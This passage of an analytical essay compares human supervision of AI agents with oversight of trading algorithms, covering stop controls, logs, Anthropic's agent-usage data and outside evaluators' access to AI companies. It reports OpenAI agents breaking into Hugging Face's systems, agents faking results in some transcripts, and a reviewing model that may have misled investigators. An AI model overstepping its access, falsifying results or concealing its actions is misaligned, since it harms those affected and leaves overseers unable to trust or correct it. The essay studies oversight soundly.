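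Nobody has published counts like these for trading firms, but the counts still give only the numerator of a frequency. Researchers could get the denominator by planting known faults in an agent's work and counting how many its users stopped.

### What the supervisor does not know

Supervisors of AI agents, like many of Lange's traders, know only part of the system, but mostly for a different reason. A trading firm could show a trader the rest of the code, but nobody at Anthropic wrote down the steps by which Claude chooses an action, so there is no complete description to show a supervisor. The supervisors' position is closer to that of Tyler Capital's staff.

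An agent has one advantage over Tyler Capital's system, because it can describe its plan in words and a user can object before it acts. Users often interrupt to supply information the agent lacks. But a written plan helps a supervisor only if the agent follows it and the supervisor knows enough to see what is wrong with it. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent through complex technical work. Even if they can, that would not show that they can oversee it, since a novice may get a working program and be unable to see the security hole in it.

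Part of the ignorance comes from dividing the work between companies. Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but it cannot reliably link the separate requests from a customer's agent into a single session or see whether the customer's staff review the results. The customer knows what the agent is for and who checks it, but knows little about how the model makes decisions. At the firms Lange studied, the work was divided between teams rather than companies.

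One group of tool calls in Anthropic's data came from agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit on their own. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude gave the group an average of 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not determine whether any of the trades were real. The low risk score may be right if most of them were simulations or tiny bets, but it comes from looking at one action at a time, and most of Knight Capital's 4 million trades would probably have looked harmless that way too.

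The evidence for partial knowledge is firmer here than it was in the trading rooms. Lange couldn't tell whether "That I don't know" was ignorance or discretion, whereas Anthropic lists what it cannot see, even though those gaps make its study less valuable. It remains uncertain how much the ignorance matters. A programmer who can't explain why an agent wrote a function can still test the function, but Anthropic says that supervision may develop more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

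### What a stop control has to reach

Tyler Capital's staff took almost 30 minutes to press their kill switch, and Knight's staff kept looking for the fault while the orders continued. The trading cases are therefore much better evidence that stop controls exist than that they keep people in charge.

A stop control can do that with an agent only if somebody notices the problem in time. A programmer watching a 45-second turn probably will, but this is less clear for agents that run for hours or in large numbers. Anthropic estimates that 73 per cent of the tool calls in its sample had a person in the loop in some way. The true share is probably lower, because when its staff checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved but sometimes wrong that somebody was. A person in the loop may also have given an instruction and then left.

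The control must also reach everything the agent has started. Interrupting Claude Code ends the current turn but doesn't recall an e-mail, much as cancelling a firm's orders leaves it holding the shares it has already bought. According to Anthropic, only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, most of them presumably minor. The estimate also has to rely on the information in a single request, which may not show whether there is a backup that would let someone undo a deletion.

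Finally, the agent must not hide what it has done. Knight's staff had 97 e-mails they could have read. Staff who relied on an agent's own reports would lose that chance if the agent deleted or falsified them. Trading firms have been able to assume that a runaway program leaves an accurate log, apart from ordinary bugs like the one that silenced a Citigroup control in 2021. METR's incidents are a reason not to assume this about agents, and to keep the logs where an agent can't reach them.

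Anthropic argues that agents can contribute to oversight by stopping themselves. Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and the gap widens on harder tasks. In its summary, Anthropic says that on the most complex tasks Claude Code pauses more than twice as often as people interrupt it. In the detailed discussion, Anthropic uses the same ratio to compare pauses on the most complex tasks with pauses on the simplest, so it is safer to rely on the direction than on the number. The most common reason for pausing, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice of approaches. Only 11 per cent of pauses were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

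An AI agent's pauses to ask questions resemble the throttles on trading algorithms, but a throttle counts executions and doesn't depend on the algorithm's uncertainty. An agent pauses only when something in the model or the product leads it to, and one that is confidently wrong will not ask. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### What developers let outsiders see

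Most of the numbers on AI agents so far come from the company that sells the agent. Like Tyler Capital, Anthropic volunteered its information and could hope to influence its industry's standard. It recommends that governments not require people to approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Citigroup's 711 warnings suggest that this may well be right, but Anthropic also benefits from the recommendation, because its product is more useful when customers have to supervise it less.

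Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's figures. Claude assigned the scores for risk, autonomy and human involvement, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The researchers did validate the method on internal data where they could. The figures cover only Claude, so agents from other developers may behave differently or attract more careless users.

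Some outsiders have had more access to AI companies, on terms similar to those ethnographers of trading face. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain one of its models to do serious harm, which OpenAI ran before releasing the model openly. METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. But the review's scope was deliberately narrow, and a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's post before publication. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read non-public evidence, but each company could approve what non-public evidence METR used.

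The most detailed visit followed an accident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, reported what they could learn in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, about as many as Min and Borch had at Tyler Capital.

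OpenAI at first planned to give the investigators two days and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too, and they had to request data instead of retrieving it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

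The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published the next day, notes that the agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. These omissions are serious for human oversight. The investigators could describe what the agents did hour by hour, but their task did not include finding out who at OpenAI might have noticed, when, or what those people did about it. The SEC's order on Knight is most useful on those points.

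There was also far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident. They acknowledge that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also report that at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked, although all the fakes they found were small and obvious experiments. Claude's classification of Claude's actions carries a milder version of the same risk, since a model may share the blind spots of the agents it is judging.

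OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They admit they were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Monahan and Fisher worried about this kind of self-censorship, which researchers seldom acknowledge in print.

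Readers on the online forum LessWrong disagreed about how much the terms had compromised the *Brief independent investigation*. One argued that no other industry would call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite the investigators next time. The same reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return. Both points are sound. The extra visits improved the answers to the seven questions but did not add a question about whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

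### Evaluators with a desk

Anthropic and OpenAI soon promised outside evaluators much more access. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic had promised outside evaluators lasting access. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, they would have the same access as employees. Amodei said they should be able to assess whether staff follow safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

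An outsider who can see whether staff follow their own procedures could support a claim about what staff do in practice, which six days with transcripts could not. But CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators under the promises, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

Staff also have to feel free to talk to researchers. CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the remaining employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about talking to outsiders, and they may become as guarded as the traders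 who told Lange they did not know.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised. The evaluators get less access than employees do. OpenAI offers them "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI presents the arrangement as fulfilling a voluntary White House accord from late September and doesn't mention Altman's earlier pledge.

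Even so, Apollo's access to OpenAI goes well beyond anything a trading firm has allowed. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 500 working days, while the longest stays in each of the three trading studies add up to about 56. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. The second question is close to the one the August investigation had to leave out.

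Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI are clearer than those in the trading studies. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Lange also signed a confidentiality agreement, but her readers don't know what was in it.

One of the terms bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Such a rule might have kept Duterme from reporting the Belgian trader's remark that his desk always found something to tell the inspectors, because the bank probably wouldn't have confirmed it and nobody had written it down. Apollo is at least allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The rule will matter less for claims about models, which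 Apollo can test, than for claims about whether tired staff read their alerts.

Selection also works differently than in trading. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so evaluators who have been inside four of them have covered far more of that industry than sociologists have covered of the trading industry. But much of the supervision happens at the thousands of customers who build agents on those models, and an evaluator at a developer's office sees little of it. A trading firm that let a language model send its orders would be one of those customers. A researcher would need the firm's permission to study how its staff supervised the agent, and the firm would still have a strategy to protect.
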